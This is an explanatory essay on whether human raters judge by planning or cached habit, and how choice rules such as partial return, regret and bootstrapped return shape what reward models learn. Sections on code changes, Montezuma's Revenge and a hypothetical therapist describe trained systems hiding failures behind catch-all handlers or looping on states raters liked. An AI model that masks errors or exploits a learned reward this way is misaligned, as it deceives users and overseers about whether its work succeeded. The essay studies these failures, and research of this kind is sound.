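# Whether human feedback reflects model-based or habitual evaluation, and why it matters for reward models

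## Two ways of judging an action, and how judgements train a reward model

Psychologists and neuroscientists distinguish two ways of judging an action. In model-based evaluation, a person uses a mental model of the situation to predict the action's consequences and judges how good they would be. In model-free evaluation, the person relies on a cached value, which is a stored value learned from the outcomes of past actions of that kind, without predicting what will happen in the present case.

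The distinction matters for AI because developers train AI systems partly on human judgements. Raters score or compare a system's outputs, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This method usually assumes that raters always reach their judgements in the same way. But a rater who thinks ahead and a rater who relies on a cached value can give opposite judgements of the same output, and the reward model's training data includes only the judgement, not how the rater reached it.

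### Model-based evaluation, model-free evaluation and habit

The distinction grew out of an argument about rats in mazes. Stimulus-response theorists, who dominated psychology in the first half of the twentieth century, held that practice strengthens a link between a situation and a movement. Edward Tolman held that the animal learns a map of the maze and uses it to find its way. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes how rats that had explored a maze with no reward in it later learned the way to a reward faster than rats new to the maze. That is hard to explain unless they had learned something like a map during the first exploration.

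The present vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn which actions bring the most reward. Reward, in this field, is what is good about a state or action in itself; value adds the reward expected to follow from it. Model-based evaluation computes the value of an action *a* by summing over its possible outcomes *o*:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability that the action leads to the outcome, and U(o) is how good the outcome would be. If the person learns that an outcome has become worse or more likely, the sum changes at once. But this calculation takes effort. When one decision leads to another, the person has to search a branching tree of actions and results, which soon requires more working memory than people realistically have.

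Model-free evaluation skips the search and looks up a number, Q. After each outcome the number moves a little way towards what actually happened:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward received, α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and the term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. With α = 0.1, the latest outcome carries a tenth of the weight in the new Q, the one before it nine hundredths, and earlier outcomes progressively less. This simple form suits an action whose whole result arrives at once. When results arrive over many steps, the learner uses the prediction at the next step in place of the reward still to come. Either way, as Dolan and Dayan put it, the method replaces computation with memory. Looking up Q takes almost no computation, but Q summarises past outcomes, so news about the present doesn't change it until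 new outcomes arrive. Laboratory tests such as outcome devaluation and the two-step task exploit this lag. Their results also suggest that the two ways of judging are ends of a spectrum, since a mixture often describes people's choices best.

Many authors use "habitual" and "model-free" as synonyms, so asking whether human feedback is habitual often means asking whether it is model-free. The terms differ slightly, because a habit is a response that a familiar situation triggers whether or not the person still wants its outcome. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) compares the classic account, in which the situation triggers the response directly, with the model-free account, in which the situation calls up stored values for the available actions and the person uses those values to choose.

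Direct triggering needs no stored value, and there is some evidence that habits can form without one. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) used a task with no external reward and varied only how often participants were instructed to make a given choice. More repetition produced a stronger habit, and this kind of habit had little relation to measures based on value. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* also describes a bias towards repeating actions that does not depend directly on past rewards. However, Nebe and colleagues found no overlap between the various laboratory measures of habit, and no link between any of them and the habits people reported in daily life, so it is unclear whether the measures capture the same thing.

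The difference matters in practice for rating. A reviewer who approves out of habit every change that follows a familiar template may have no stored judgement of how good the template is. Bad results would then have no cached value to lower, and the reviewer might keep approving such changes until they had practised a different response.

### A worked example: two code changes

Suppose a rater compares two proposed changes to a program. Change A adds a catch-all error handler, which intercepts any failure and lets the program carry on. Change B lets the program stop and report the error. *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing*, a forum post, gives a typical example of A: a function fetches a number from a database and, if the fetch fails, logs a warning and returns 0. The rest of the program then receives the same value whether the fetch failed or the number really was 0.

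The rater has seen many catch-all handlers keep small scripts running and many crashes disrupt an afternoon's work. From this experience, the rater has cached a good value for A and a slightly bad one for B. In this program, however, a hidden failure would corrupt important records. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Change A: catch-all handler | Change B: stop and report |
|---|---|---|
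| Cached value | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Outcomes in this program | +0.5 with probability 0.7; −4 with probability 0.3 | −0.1 for certain |
| Expected value | −0.85 | −0.1 |

The expected value of A is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−4) = 0.35 − 1.2 = −0.85. A rater who looks ahead prefers B, while one who relies on cached values prefers A.

If α = 0.1, the rater must experience the bad outcome at least twice before the ranking changes. The first bad outcome lowers A's cached value from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.1 × (−4 − 0.6) = 0.14, which is still above B's −0.2, so the rater still prefers A. A second lowers it to 0.14 + 0.1 × (−4 − 0.14) = −0.274, and the rater then prefers B. Good outcomes between the two failures slow the change further. With three results of +0.5 between them, A's cached value is about −0.19 after the second failure, still slightly above B's.

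Foresight can be no better than the mental model behind it. A scores higher than B whenever the chance of the bad outcome is below about 13 per cent. A rater who thinks carefully but puts that chance at 10 per cent gets +0.05 for A and picks it, which is also the choice the cache gives. A single verdict therefore does not show whether the rater used foresight or the cache. Telling them apart requires a case where the two should give different answers, and some knowledge of what the rater believed.

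Professional advice tends to favor B. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* includes a standard prompt that instructs the coding model to make errors visible: "do not add broad try/catch blocks or success-shaped fallbacks".

### From pairwise judgements to a trained system

The word "model" has three meanings here. The rater's mental model, which is the model in "model-based", predicts what an action will lead to. The reward model is software that predicts what raters will say. The language model is the AI system that writes the text or code under review. A reward model can learn from model-free judgements because "model-free" means that the rater judged without using a mental model.

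Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out the basic method on simulated robots and Atari video games. The AI system acts, and the software picks out pairs of short clips of its behaviour. A person watches each pair and says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that the two cannot be compared. Incomparable pairs are dropped. The software then fits a reward function R to the stored answers, on the assumption that people choose according to a logistic rule:

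P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

For a clip, R is the partial return, the sum of the predicted rewards inside it. The probability that a person prefers one clip to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and as the gap widens, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring clip approaches one. The paper compares this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points predicts who will win. It also allows a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people make slips even when the right answer is obvious.

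Fitting means choosing R to minimise the cross-entropy loss. For each comparison with a clear winner, the loss is −log of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice, so a confident wrong prediction adds much more to the loss than an uncertain one. In the code example, if the score in the logistic rule is the number the rater consults and there are no random slips, raters who use the cache see a gap of 0.8 in favour of A and choose A about 69 per cent of the time. Raters who look ahead see a gap of 0.75 in favour of B and choose A about 32 per cent of the time. If a rater picks A, a reward model that predicted 69 per cent incurs a loss of 0.37, and one that predicted 32 per cent incurs 1.14. Over many comparisons, the loss is lowest when the fitted gap matches the gap that produced the choices. A reward model trained on raters who use the cache therefore scores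 A higher, while one trained on raters who look ahead scores B higher.

The fitted reward model then takes the raters' place. The AI system produces new behaviour, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This reduces the amount of human feedback needed. Christiano and colleagues needed human answers on less than one per cent of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. However, errors in the raters' judgements also carry over to the scoring of new behaviour. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour catch-all handlers will reward them in programs no rater has looked at.

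Language models go through the same sequence. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. He calls the reward signal a proxy at best, which is why developers also restrain the optimisation. Alongside human preference data, developers now use example answers for the model to imitate in this later stage of training and, for tasks such as mathematics, rewards based on software checks that need no human rater.

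All of this depends on the choice rule. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that reward learning commonly assumes that a single preference model, based on a single hidden reward function, generated the answers. That model usually uses partial return. Alternatives are regret, which is the shortfall from the best available decisions, and bootstrapped return, which adds the rater's estimate of future reward to the partial return.

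Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, proposes that something like the code example has happened in practice, because raters punish a visible crash more than a quietly wrong result and training on their feedback therefore teaches systems to hide failures. He ran an automatic scanner over 955 files attributed to AI and 955 matched files by human programmers, and it found 263 failures of exception handling in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. The human files had more failures on unsupervised background tasks, 96 to 80, so the scanner was not harsher on AI code in every category.

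The pattern looks real, but its cause is unclear. Parris matched the files by language and size, not by kind of program, and he did not compare a model before and after training on human feedback. *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing* attributes the pattern to reinforcement learning that penalises crashes and failed tests. Automatic tests can apply that penalty without human raters, so the pattern could arise without human feedback.

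### Rewarding steps and rewarding results

Developers also have to decide whether to reward an AI system for its final result, whatever the steps (outcome-based supervision), or for the steps it takes, as a judge assesses them (process-based supervision). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the outcome reward as 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 if not, and the process reward as a sum of scores, one for each step.

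Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used both ways of judging on school mathematics problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. For outcome-based supervision, a program compared the system's final number with the reference answer. For process-based supervision, people read the system's working and marked the first step with a major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

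Rating steps rather than results need not be model-free, because process and outcome describe what earns the reward, while model-based and model-free describe how a judge arrives at a score. Uesato and colleagues note that a person rating intermediate steps may be judging the steps directly or deferring to their resulting outcomes. Their instructions asked for some of both. A step counted as a major mistake if the information in it was wrong, or if the correct solution could no longer be reached without undoing it. Spotting wrong information may need only recognition. Deciding whether the solution can still be reached means looking ahead, although the annotators had the reference solution, which must have made it easier.

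### Choosing one's own action and rating another's

Most of the psychology research studies people choosing for themselves, who update their cached values based on what happens to them after they act. A rater often doesn't learn the outcome. Someone who approves change A may never hear about the corrupted records. If so, there is no r to update the cached value, and A stays at +0.6. The rater's mental model isn't corrected by the outcome either, but the rater can still revise it by reading the program or its documentation.

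People may not have cached values for actions they have only seen or read about. Dolan and Dayan hold that new cached values come only through direct experience. Yet people readily condemn violent acts they have never committed, and Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, suggests two ways they could have acquired cached values for such acts. People may learn values by watching others, and she cites a study in which learning by observation engaged brain structures similar to those for learning by experience. Alternatively, the model-based system may simulate actions offline and train the model-free system on the imagined results. Either route would let a rater apply cached values to somebody else's work, but both are proposals about moral judgement, and neither has been shown to operate in people who rate AI outputs.

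Research on social attitudes is somewhat closer to the case of rating outputs. *Model-Based and Model-Free Social Cognition* extends cached values from actions to other people. In related experiments that Melnikoff and colleagues review, the more a partner had rewarded participants in the past, the more they liked that partner and the more often they chose them, regardless of what they now knew about the partner's worth. But the participants were choosing whom to deal with and received the rewards themselves, whereas a rater usually gains nothing from the better of two outputs.

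Working conditions also differ. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a description of one or two sentences for each task and then several hundred to several thousand comparisons, which took three to five seconds each on average. That leaves little time for elaborate planning, though clips of one or two seconds hardly require it. Nebe and colleagues cite evidence that people cannot overrule a habitual response within a window of up to about 600 milliseconds. The contractors took far longer than that, so speed alone would not force such raters into habit. Thousands of near-identical comparisons in a row might encourage it, since repetition strengthened habits in the unrewarded task.

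## Formal analysis: what a reward model learns from each kind of judgement

The logistic choice rule converts a rater's scores into choice probabilities, but it doesn't specify what the rater is scoring. Researchers have proposed three formulas for the score, and a reward model that uses the wrong one can learn a goal that nobody has.

A segment is the stretch of behaviour that a rater sees. It runs from a starting state s₀ to a final state, and the AI system takes an action aₜ in every state sₜ before the last. The reward for each step is r(sₜ, aₜ). V*(s) is the value of state s to an agent that makes the best possible decisions from there on. Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and making the best possible decisions afterwards.

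### Three formulas and one corridor

Partial return = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

Bootstrapped return = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(final state)

The sums are over the steps in the segment. Regret is the total value given up by the actions in a segment, so a rater who judges by regret prefers the segment with the lower total. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) argues for bootstrapped return. The V in bootstrapped return has no star because it is the rater's own estimate of the reward still to come, which may be wrong.

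All three kinds of judgement can disagree even in a corridor of nine squares. The treasure is at the right-hand end, and each step gives a reward of −1. In path P, a robot starts two squares from the treasure and walks two squares away from it. In path Q, it starts at the left-hand end, eight squares from the treasure, and walks two squares towards it. The values below leave out the reward for the treasure, which would add the same amount to both.

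| Score | Path P (from 2 squares away to 4) | Path Q (from 8 squares away to 6) | The rater prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | neither |
| Regret | 4 | 0 | Q |
| Bootstrapped return | −2 − 4 = −6 | −2 − 6 = −8 | P |

Each step of P has a reward of −1 and lengthens the remaining walk by one step, so each step has a regret of 2. Q has zero regret. But P leaves the robot closer to the treasure, so it has the higher bootstrapped return. Under the logistic rule, a rater who judges by regret picks Q about 98 per cent of the time, and one who judges by bootstrapped return picks P about 88 per cent of the time.

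When actions have deterministic results and the rater's V is correct, regret equals V*(s₀) minus the bootstrapped return, so it accounts for how good the starting state was. The two formulas therefore give the same preference between segments that start in the same state, such as two answers to the same prompt.

Now suppose the rater wrongly believes the corridor wraps round, so that stepping off the left-hand end brings the robot out at the treasure. The last square of Q now seems to be three steps from the treasure instead of six. Q's bootstrapped return rises to −5, so a rater who judges by bootstrapped return switches from P to Q. Q's regret also rises, from 0 to 4, because the robot appears to have started next to the treasure and walked away, so a rater who judges by regret no longer has a preference. Partial return doesn't change. Marklund and Van Roy use a similar grid to argue against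 partial return, since people's choices plainly depend on what they think will happen next. In experiments, regret also fits human raters' preferences better than partial return does.

### What comparisons based on regret reveal

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that comparisons based on regret are enough to recover the best behaviour. The proof assumes that raters compare every possible pair of segments of a given length infinitely often, and that the learner knows how the environment works.

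A reward function that minimises the loss on such data must reproduce the raters' choice probabilities exactly, so it must rank all segments in the same order. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only if every action in the segment was a best action, so the top-ranked segments are exactly those made up of best actions. Because the data cover every segment, this top group contains every best action in every state, which determines the optimal policies (a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state). The learned reward function has the same top group as the raters' own, so it has the same optimal policies, though the two functions may differ in other ways. The proof holds whether or not raters make random errors.

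Partial return offers no such guarantee. In one counterexample, an agent chooses once between a safe action with reward 0 and a risky action that leads with equal probability to a win or to a loss with reward −10. If the win's reward is 11, the risky action averages 0.5 and is better than the safe one. If it is 9, the risky action averages −0.5 and is worse. A rater who compares partial returns without error ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss third in both cases, so no learner can tell from the rankings which action is better.

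A rater who judges by regret gives different answers for a win of 11 and a win of 9. With a win of 11, gambling has a regret of 0 and playing safe has a regret of 0.5, so the rater prefers gambling to playing safe, even if the gamble lost. With a win of 9, the rater prefers playing safe, even if the gamble won. To answer this way, the rater has to judge the decision and ignore the luck. The simpler version of regret, which subtracts the bootstrapped return from the starting value, penalises the agent for bad luck and fails in the same way as partial return.

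This counterexample depends on raters who never make mistakes. Under the logistic rule, a rater would choose the safe result over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. In principle a learner could use that difference to tell the two values apart, but raters would have to answer the same obvious question a huge number of times.

Two other failures remain even when raters do make mistakes. First, partial-return choices between segments of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to every reward, because the constant cancels out. If a task can end early, such a constant can change the best policy. In the corridor, changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 would give the robot a reason to avoid the treasure for ever. Second, partial-return choices between single-step segments cannot reveal the discount factor, which sets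 how much later rewards count, because these segments contain no later rewards. Developers usually collect single-step comparisons for language models, where one whole answer counts as one step.

The guarantee for regret requires a rater who can recognise the best action. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* acknowledges that people will do this less well where they have less expertise. In the wrap-around corridor, for example, suppose the rater approves of walking left because they wrongly believe there is a shortcut. If the learner knows there is no shortcut but assumes that the rater knows this too, it will conclude that there is something valuable at the left-hand end.

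The original formula also assumes that the agent would act optimally after each action. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) identifies this as a source of error when the segments come from weaker agents. It instead measures regret against what the agent that produced each segment would achieve.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply this version of regret to language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by how they expect it to continue and by what the writer could have done instead. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, a small model trained with their method scored 80.5 per cent, against 77.3 per cent with direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The training comparisons for mathematics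 came from checking answers, and those for general quality were synthetic, so the results support regret as a training objective but provide little evidence about how human raters judge.

### The Alignment Theorem: separating goals from beliefs

With bootstrapped return, we no longer need to assume that the rater's beliefs are true. Marklund and Van Roy prove this in their Alignment Theorem, which connects preferences over segments, which raters can compare, to preferences over lotteries of endless futures. These lotteries are probability distributions over everything that might happen from now on. An AI system ought to serve people's preferences over these lotteries, but nobody can ask a person to compare two endless futures.

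The theorem has two axioms:

1. Some reward function expresses the person's preferences between lotteries, so that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected total reward in the long run.
2. The person imagines a single way in which the future unfolds after any segment, and prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the lottery that begins with it and continues in the imagined way. In this imagined future, the share of time spent in each state over the long run must not depend on the starting point.

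If both hold, there is a reward function r and a value function V whose bootstrapped returns match all the person's preferences between segments. In any such pair, r also expresses the person's preferences between endless futures. A learner can therefore fit r and V together, discard V and train the AI system on r.

The second axiom requires the person's picture of the future to be consistent, but the picture can be false. The relative reward is the person's true reward minus the average reward per step that they expect in the long run. A segment's worth is the sum of its relative rewards plus V, the relative value of its final state, which makes it a bootstrapped return. The person's beliefs affect the relative reward only through the expected average. That average is the same for every state because the long-run share of time spent in each state doesn't depend on the starting point, so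 subtracting it from every step leaves the ranking of endless futures unchanged. All other effects of the beliefs are in V.

In the corridor, a rater who believes in the shortcut assigns a high value to the left-hand end. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can capture this value in V and still infer that the rater wants only the treasure. This argument requires futures that never end. If a task can stop early, the comparisons would have to include the idle time afterwards, or the constant would matter again.

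Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated raters who both wanted a robot to reach the top right-hand corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed that the robot could walk through a wall and come out on the opposite side. Their choices differed, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both. The learner needed about 15,000 comparisons of short segments to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where rewards ran from 0 to 1. Learning slowed when values were large relative to rewards. It sped up when both segments in a pair ended in the same state, because V then cancels out. The simulated raters followed the formula exactly, so the test shows that the algorithm works but not that people judge this way.

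The table below gives their results for learners that assume the right or the wrong formula. "Yes" means that, with unlimited comparisons, the learned reward function agrees with the rater's preferences, and "no" means it may not. In the two rows for regret, the learner knows how the environment works.

| The rater judges by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
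|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Regret, with true beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

Bootstrapped return does best because it includes partial return as the special case where V is zero everywhere. It still fails when a rater with false beliefs judges by regret. Regret compares each action with the best alternative, so the false beliefs affect the score at every step, and a single term for the final state can't account for them.

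### When the learner mistakes value for reward

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses what happens if the learner makes the usual assumption that raters judge by partial return, but they actually judge by bootstrapped return. The analysis assigns rewards to states. Suppose a rater compares a move from state s₀ to state x with a move from s₀ to state y. The bootstrapped returns are r(s₀) + V(x) and r(s₀) + V(y). The first term cancels, so the choice depends only on V(x) − V(y). The learner, however, explains the same choice by r̂(x) − r̂(y), where r̂ is the reward function it is fitting. The fit is best when the two differences are equal. If the comparisons connect all the states, directly or indirectly, the learned reward must equal the value V plus a constant.

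This result is exact for one-step comparisons from a shared starting state. With longer segments, the learned reward mixes reward and value.

A three-state example shows that this can do harm, even though the AI system would earn reward for making progress. An agent starts in a waiting state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to a goal state, where the reward is M. After the goal it always returns to the waiting state.

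Let M = 20 and ε = 1/15. The agent spends an average of 15 steps in the waiting state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal, so a full cycle averages 17 steps. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 per cycle, or 19/17 ≈ 1.12 per step. No policy does better. The worst policy is to move to the intermediate state and stay there, which averages −1 per step.

Suppose the learned reward is correct except in the intermediate state, where it is x instead of −1. Under this learned reward, staying there earns x per step, while going round the cycle earns an average of (20 + x)/17 per step. Staying therefore looks better when x exceeds 1.25, and the trained agent switches from the best policy to the worst, even though the goal still has a much higher learned reward than the intermediate state. The paper's example uses a learned reward of M/20 in the intermediate state. With M = 20 that is 1, which is too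 low to cause the switch here. A reward of 1 would cause it if ε were below 1/19, because the longer wait would lower the cycle's average reward per step.

If raters judge by value, the learned reward goes far beyond the threshold:

| State | True reward | Learned reward (value, with the waiting state set to 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 16.76 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.88 |

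Staying in the intermediate state now appears to earn 16.76 per step, compared with about 2.10 for the full cycle. A much weaker confusion of value with reward would also produce the worst policy. With these numbers, if the learned reward is a weighted average of true reward and value, a weight of about 13 per cent on value is enough.

The error comes from adding values up over time. The intermediate state has a high value because the goal comes next, and each additional step there credits the agent again for reaching a goal it never reaches. An agent that only compared the learned scores of the next states would correctly move on to the goal, which scores 18.88 against the intermediate state's 16.76.

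Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable: the agent can't often return to states with high reward, and it can often return to states with high value but low reward. They cite an AI system trained to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a learned reward function. The player has to cross a ladder to reach a key, but the system stayed on the top rung indefinitely. This is what the theory predicts if raters approved of reaching the ladder because the key came next. But a learned reward function can go wrong in other ways, so the behaviour alone doesn't show how the raters judged. In another game, Private Eye, the system moved back and forth beneath a suspect's window, and the paper attributes part of this behaviour to a different error, in which almost catching the suspect earned reward.

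The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Professionals may approve of transcripts in which a patient resists a compulsion for one minute, because this is a step towards recovery. A system that treated the step as the goal could repeat one-minute exercises indefinitely, especially since patients who recover stop attending therapy.

### When the confusion does little harm

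*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if raters instead judge by regret, a learner that assumes they judge by partial return recovers the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s). This is regret with the sign reversed, so the best action in every state scores 0 and any other action scores below 0. An agent that treats these scores as rewards can total at most 0, and only by taking a best action every time, so the optimal policies stay the same.

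In the three-state example, moving on from the intermediate state has an advantage of 0, while staying there has an advantage of −1 − 19/17, or about −2.12. An agent that sums advantages therefore loses about 2.12 for each step it waits, while one that sums values gains 16.76. Both scores come from raters who look ahead correctly, but advantage compares each action with the best available one, which removes the credit for being in a good position.

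Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why reward learning has worked so well despite a poor model of how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) gives the same explanation for why a partial-return learner did well on choices from people the researchers had trained to judge by regret. The learned scores can even speed up training, because the agent learns from them immediately whether an action was good.

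This protection requires the highest score in every state to be exactly 0, and a learner working from limited data will only approximate that. Small errors matter if the agent can loop. It can collect reward for ever if some loop has a positive total, so it has no reason to finish the task, but if every loop has a negative total, it will try to finish as soon as possible, even if it ought to continue. Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs by comparing agents that added up the learned scores with agents that simply chose the highest-scoring action in each state. Performance differed in 75 runs, and 73 of those differences were in the direction expected from the loop totals. Including idle steps after the end of a task in the comparisons brought the highest scores closer to 0 but didn't eliminate the problem.

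Choosing the highest-scoring action avoids the problem because it doesn't require adding up scores. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) trains a policy directly on comparisons, without fitting a reward function, on the assumption that the comparisons reflect regret.

Knox and colleagues argue that the training of chat models already resembles this approach, because developers train the model to give high-scoring answers without adding up the scores over the conversation. If the score is really an advantage, this is the right way to use it. The risk should therefore increase when developers treat the same kind of score as a reward and add it up over many steps, since an agent could then raise its total by repeating a step that raters liked only because of where it led.

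### Whether the rater computed the value or retrieved it

None of these papers distinguishes a value the rater works out from one the rater retrieves from a cache, so the next two points are inferences from the formulas, not published results.

First, adding a term for the final state cannot remove a value that a rater has cached on an action. In the example of the two code changes, the rater's cached values favoured the catch-all handler by 0.8. Suppose the rater adds the cached value to the score whenever the action appears. The added value doesn't depend on the state the segment ends in, so a learner that fits r and V together will make it part of r. Showing the rater pairs that end in the same state doesn't help either, because V cancels out but the gap of 0.8 between the two actions remains. The Alignment Theorem doesn't apply to this rater, because the rater's preference between segments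 no longer follows from a preference between the futures they lead to.

A reward model can learn the wrong rewards even when raters' cached values are correct. Suppose raters in the three-state example have cached the correct values of 16.76 for moving on from the intermediate state and 14.65 for staying there. They rank the two actions correctly, but a learner can fit their choices exactly by setting V to zero and treating the cached values as rewards. Staying then appears to earn 14.65 per step, against 2.10 for the full cycle, so the agent stays. There is another problem when raters compare single answers from a language model. Each answer has its own final state, which is the prompt followed by that answer, so we can't tell from the data how much of its score belongs to the action and how much to the state.

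Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reaches a similar result for a rater's default tendencies, such as a liking for familiar formats. In this model, the log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of the odds of picking one option over the other) are

log-odds = η + β × Δ

where Δ is the difference in reward that the rater would see after full deliberation, β is how much attention the rater pays to it, and η is the default tendency. If each option has a fixed amount of default appeal and attention is constant, the standard reward model fits the choices perfectly. The reward it learns is then the true reward multiplied by β, plus the default appeal. A habit of approving a familiar template could enter the data in this way, as a default with no stored value behind it.

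Because the fit is perfect, the developer cannot detect a consistent default from the data. Uneven attention is easier to detect because it can violate a rule that a consistent default satisfies. If a single score explains all the choices, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. Xing found departures from this rule, larger than chance would produce, in human votes on pairs of language models from the website Chatbot Arena.

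The second inference is that we cannot tell from ratings gathered in an unchanging environment whether raters computed their values or retrieved them. With enough experience of a stable environment, a cached value settles close to the average outcome, which is also what a planner with an accurate mental model would calculate. Both kinds of rater then make the same choices with the same probabilities, so a learner fits the same reward function to both, however much data of this kind it has.

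A mistaken rating doesn't show which kind of evaluation produced it either. The raters who preferred the catch-all handler by 0.8 might have relied on cached values. They might equally have been planners who thought hidden failures impossible and valued an uninterrupted run at 0.7 instead of 0.5, since 0.7 − (−0.1) is also 0.8. Xing proves more generally that, without further assumptions, comparisons alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults. Log-odds of 0.8 could reflect a reward difference of 0.8 with full attention, a difference of 1.6 with half the attention, or a default of 0.8 and no difference in reward.

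In a second data set, of perceptual comparisons, Xing found that response times helped reveal how large the difference between two options was, which a single choice does not show. A more direct test would use the lag in cached values. Researchers would change what an action leads to, tell the rater about the change, and collect new ratings before the rater has experienced any new outcomes.

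## Laboratory choice tasks that separate planning from habit

Psychologists use choice tasks to test whether people are planning or acting from habit. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes a familiar reward worthless and sees whether the person keeps working for it. In the two-step task, the experimenter looks at how each reward changes the person's next choice. Much of the evidence that people judge actions both by planning and by habit comes from these tests, but researchers disagree about what each one measures.

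### Outcome devaluation

The procedure comes from work with rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then devalues the pellets, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea, and returns the rat to the lever. The experimenter withholds pellets during this test because even a purely model-free learner would eventually stop pressing if it kept receiving pellets it didn't want. Without them, the rat will press less only if it knows that the lever produces pellets and takes into account that it no longer wants any.

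*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic result that rats press a lever less for devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. Researchers treat this persistence as the mark of a habit, but it doesn't show which kind of learning produced it. A rat would persist if it had a high cached value for the lever or if its surroundings triggered the pressing directly.

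In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect of training in people. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, ate one of them until they no longer wanted it, and then returned to the keys. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for the snack they were sick of, but those who had trained for three days did not.

De Wit and colleagues failed in five experiments to produce habits through extra training. In one, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks to their wrists by pressing foot pedals. Some had two training trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. Responses to that wrist's signal fell by 74 per cent on average, against 2 per cent for the other wrist, with no reliable difference between the two groups. A second experiment replaced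 the shocks with unpleasant noises and gave some people 96 trials per signal over two days. They persisted no more than people who had four. Extra training also had no effect in two repeats of the snack experiment or in a game with coins that lost their value.

*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) trained people through a phone app they used in daily life, and longer training did make them less sensitive to devaluation. But the people who used the app most, and therefore had the most practice and rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed, so habit formation evidently depends on more than the number of repetitions.

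Two other teams repeated the snack experiment and again found no effect of extra training, but most people in both groups hardly changed their behaviour after devaluation. The teams concluded that the task creates habits within a single day. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue instead that many of these people still wanted the food. They didn't have to eat the snacks during the test, so a person who was full could sensibly keep collecting them for later.

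To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that earned participants money, then announced that one of the two would now cost money. Both the briefly trained and the heavily trained participants pressed much less for it. A statistical procedure sorted the 107 participants into 71 who adjusted strongly and 36 who adjusted less. If anything, heavily trained participants were more likely to adjust strongly, with 40 of 52 in that group compared with 31 of the 55 briefly trained ones. Some people in the weaker group never pressed for the devalued picture during the test, but they had pressed so rarely during training that their scores had almost no room to fall.

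People for whom the devaluation had worked less well, judging by how pleasant they found each outcome, also changed their behaviour less. The rank correlation was 0.32 in the new experiment, and 0.20 and 0.28 in the data from the two snack studies. Weak devaluation therefore probably explains some of the apparent habits, but correlations this small leave most of the variation between people unexplained. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues didn't run the snack version alongside their own, and an announcement about money may encourage planning more than a full stomach does. They reply that the tasks that have shown an effect of training also announced the change in words.

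The same difficulty would arise with raters. A reviewer who keeps approving catch-all error handlers after a warning about hidden failures may be acting out of habit, but may also doubt the warning or care little about the records.

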